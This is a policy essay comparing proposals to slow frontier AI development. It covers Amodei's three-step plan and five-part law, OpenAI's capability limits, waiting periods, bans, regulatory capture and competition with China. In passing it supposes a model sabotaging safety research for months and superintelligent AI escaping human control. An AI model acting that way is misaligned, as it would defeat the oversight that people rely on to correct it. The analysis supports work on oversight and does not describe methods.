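Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei warned that companies could not carry out some parts of the second step without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. In the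 meantime, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all expressed support for Amodei's proposal. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk's support was narrower. He thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model can prevent customers from misusing it, but the company can still use it to build a stronger one, which is what worries Amodei most.

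In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would review models shortly before release. That review would also come too late to cover a model that speeds up research inside the company. The day before Amodei published his November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

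OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

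OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Companies can compare their models this way if they test them on the same text and none of the models has trained on it.

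Perplexity measures general skill at prediction, not a model's goals or what it can do with tools. A company could make a system much more dangerous through reinforcement learning, or by running thousands of copies together, without changing its perplexity much. OpenAI would therefore also use other tests, and it wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a better guide to loss of control than perplexity.

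Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

| Proposal | Who would act | Trigger | Who would verify | What would end the restriction |
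|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, July | The US government, with other countries | A later decision to slow down | No one yet; the tools do not exist | No condition |
| Hassabis's standards body, July | A US-led body, with voluntary participation at first | A planned release | The standards body | Up to 30 days of review |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Companies, then democratic governments, then rival powers | None; he thinks the need already exists | Evaluators inside each company | Confirmation that developers have taken enough time to make their models safe |
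| Musk's suggestion, September | Each company | The company's own judgment | No one | The company's own decision |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Congress and a qualified agency | A significantly more capable model, or a capability threshold | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | The end of a waiting period, or adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI's limits, November | Leading developers together | A shared capability limit | No one named | Evidence of adequate safeguards |

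### Amodei's five elements for a law

Amodei published his second essay on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), he outlined a five-part law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The first is risk assessment. A company would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. These assessments would come earlier than most do now. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said in Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) that internal models are sometimes weeks or even a couple of months ahead of what the public knows about.

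Mowshowitz supports the requirement, particularly if outsiders audit the assessments, but thinks a company could formally comply without learning much about the danger. He cites Anthropic's separate framework for California's law as a warning.

Under the second element, government agencies or licensed private organizations would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with "a stamp of approval".

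That outcome is likely if a regulator must prove that a model is dangerous before blocking it. It is less likely if the company must prove that the model is safe, because weak tests would then be a reason not to proceed. Amodei's outline gives regulators the power to act on unacceptable risk, but a law would also have to specify what happens when nobody can estimate the risk well.

The third element is a legal requirement for companies to admit embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's. Bank supervisors work in a similar way. Sellitto said Anthropic was working with METR and the consulting firm Accenture to place auditors inside the company. Embedded evaluators could check whether staff follow the safeguards the company describes, and they could examine a model throughout training instead of first seeing it shortly before release.

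Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access because they also want to protect trade secrets. Verifying a slowdown would make it harder to provide access while protecting those secrets, for the reason Anthropic gave when it redacted METR's report. Evaluators could report limited findings, such as whether a company used a model for prohibited research, without revealing its methods, but they would still need to see those methods.

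The fourth element would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before contributing to research on making later models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei aims to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

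Sellitto's figures show why Anthropic expects this soon. Claude led almost none of the process of building a new model at the beginning of 2026, 3 percent by March, and 26 percent by August. Sellitto said that without intervention, models might train the next generation entirely by themselves as early as 2027. This extrapolates from a few months, and the last parts of the process may be the hardest to automate, but the trend leaves little time to write a law.

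The fifth element addresses the overall pace of development through capability thresholds set in law. Companies could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. This would turn an if-then commitment into a rule for every frontier company, and the rule would apply even in a close race, where Anthropic's current policy does not promise to delay. Amodei has not said where the thresholds should be or how much safety should improve for a given increase in capability. Those choices would determine whether the rule ever prevented a company from training or deploying a model.

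Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in October

Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was much weaker than Amodei's outline on the three points that matter most for enforcement.

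| Subject | October bill | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | No license required | Government agencies or licensed organizations |
| Power to block a model | The government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Regulators could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable |
| State laws | Federal law would override some of them | States could adopt stronger protections in most areas |

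The requirement to show imminent danger would be particularly hard to meet for loss of control. A model might sabotage safety research for months before anyone could show that a catastrophe was imminent, and by then a court order might not help. Safety advocates criticized the bill, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

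Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, called Amodei's essay "very good" but said Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying. He said the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported and that it did none of the sensible things in the essay. He does not believe the company wrote such a weak bill by accident, and he predicts it will keep opposing strong laws. He suggested that a fair test would be for others to draft a bill containing Amodei's five elements and ask Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly. Amodei has promised that passing as much of his outline as possible, preferably at the federal level, will be one of his top priorities.

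### What a waiting period would do

The biggest question in the debate over the pace of AI development is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI, according to an introduction on the blog Noahpinion. The most specific proposal is a waiting period, and its effect depends on how much work can continue during it.

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each generation of models. If all progress stopped during a 14-day wait, the cycle would take 134 days, about 12 percent longer. With a 90-day wait, it would take 210 days, or 75 percent longer. These figures are upper limits, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. If they worked at half the speed that the new model would make possible, a 90-day wait would add only 45 days to the cycle. In general, if work proceeds at a fraction *f* of that speed, a wait of *w* days adds *w* × (1 − *f*) days.

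| Speed of work during the wait, compared with using the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 134 days (12 percent longer) | 180 days (50 percent) | 210 days (75 percent) |
| Half speed | 127 days (6 percent) | 150 days (25 percent) | 165 days (38 percent) |
| Four-fifths speed | 123 days (2 percent) | 132 days (10 percent) | 138 days (15 percent) |

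A company could reduce the delay further by using the waiting period for work that does not need the new model, such as a long training run. It might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counts as "significantly greater" capability. To prevent this, a law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

The rule would slow development more if AI began to improve itself much faster. If a generation took 30 days, a 90-day wait could make the cycle four times as long, while a 14-day wait could lengthen it by 47 percent. Each new model might also improve more on its predecessor by then, so the older model would accomplish less during the wait. A waiting period would therefore have little effect on ordinary progress but could slow a runaway acceleration, unless older models could complete the next generation by themselves.

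The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days, even if no progress happened during them.

The proposed law does better by the same calculation. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks researchers need. If work continued at half speed during the waits, the added time would fall to six to nine months. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also thinks the proposed waits are too short, and said nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

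The time gained by slowing down would be more valuable if companies spent it on security and alignment. Once Anthropic has cleared a new model for internal use, it lets the model work on these problems during its 14-day wait, so safety researchers get the best model first. But some research, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, may make the model both safer and better at building its successor. Evaluators would have to decide whether to allow it.

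### Prohibition instead of pacing

Other critics want to stop the development of superintelligence rather than slow it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike Amodei's or OpenAI's proposals, this would give the public a say in the decision. Its end condition is also clearer, though the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus.

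Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The ban would remain even if researchers later showed they could control such systems, so it would give up benefits that the 2025 statement leaves open.

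Supporters of a ban on superintelligence argue that no one has shown how to control it, and that one failure could be final. Companies that cannot measure the danger may pass the point of no return while believing they are being careful. Under a ban, no one would have to keep deciding whether the next step is safe. But enforcers would still need to know which projects were likely to produce superintelligence, and nobody can predict exactly which abilities a training run will produce. An effective ban would therefore probably have to prohibit some models that would have been harmless.

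Amodei objects to a pause on the grounds that it is infeasible and that it is undesirable. Mowshowitz asks him to separate these objections by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, the disagreement is about enforcement, and better verification could narrow it. If he would not, the disagreement is about whether the benefits of continuing justify the risk.

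### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests. The outline gives some grounds for suspicion, because a slowdown could protect the companies that are ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that competition increases the danger but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

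The charge is weaker against the content of the plan, because the rules would exempt smaller companies, give regulators power over Anthropic's own training and leave Anthropic's liability intact. A company that wanted an easy law would be more likely to propose something like the October bill. The risk of capture would be greatest when officials set the thresholds and chose the testers, because the leading companies have most of the expertise. Congress could reduce that risk by paying evaluators from public funds and barring them from taking jobs at companies they had recently inspected.

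### Losing ground to China

Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If American companies waited 90 days in every model generation and made no progress during the waits, while Chinese developers kept the same pace, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. With 14-day waits, it would last about thirteen generations.

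Chinese developers might not keep their old pace, however, because some of them train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. Amodei would also restrict China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centers. He has endorsed three bills for this purpose: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the United States' lead is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that China would push the frontier far if it caught up.

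These restrictions make a domestic slowdown safer but may make an international one harder. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States tries to hold back China's AI industry. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called the September plan a "Cold War playbook", and Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a smaller step that Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help after an accident, but it does not let either side verify what the other is training.

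### Waiting for the others

Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days but will adopt only a 14-day wait without a law. OpenAI wants shared limits so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and it emphasizes the "real competitive cost" of pausing its most capable models in September. Each company can therefore support a slowdown in principle while continuing development until the others agree.

Some critics answer that each company should stop on its own and explain why, a position supporters call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have also defended this position against the writer Scott Alexander. Like Anthropic's case against pausing alone, the dispute depends on how much of the danger comes from a company's own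 models and how its rivals would respond.

A company that will not stop alone can still promise to accept specific limits if its rivals do, which is more useful than general support for pacing. Anthropic could commit to a 60-day wait as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same rule and admitted evaluators to check it. OpenAI could name the first capability limit it would respect if the others did. Such promises would not slow a company until its rivals accepted them, and they would show which company was delaying an agreement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the response to Amodei's plan outside Anthropic as "chilly", which suggests that a law will take longer.

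### What the proposals add to a plan for existential risk

The proposals contribute most to managing the transition to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Amodei's fifth element and OpenAI's limits would both give companies a reason to stop regardless of how careless their rivals are. Embedded evaluators would provide some of the verification that voluntary frameworks lack. But neither proposal sets a numerical threshold or defines the evidence that would allow development to resume.

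A slowdown also leaves the technical part of a plan to be worked out. Amodei would use the time to work on alignment and interpretability, improve testing and reduce operational mistakes. Those are sensible priorities, but researchers might still have no reliable way to control superintelligence when the slowdown ended. A waiting period ends on a set date, whether or not the research has succeeded, unless the agency in charge extends it.

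Almost no proposals cover governance after superintelligence. OpenAI recognizes that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, and Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Neither he nor Amodei has proposed how to make that decision or who would command such a system once a company had built it. Evaluators with broad access might notice an executive using a model to seize power, but their proposed duties concern safety practices and alignment, so they would need explicit authority to investigate the company's leaders.
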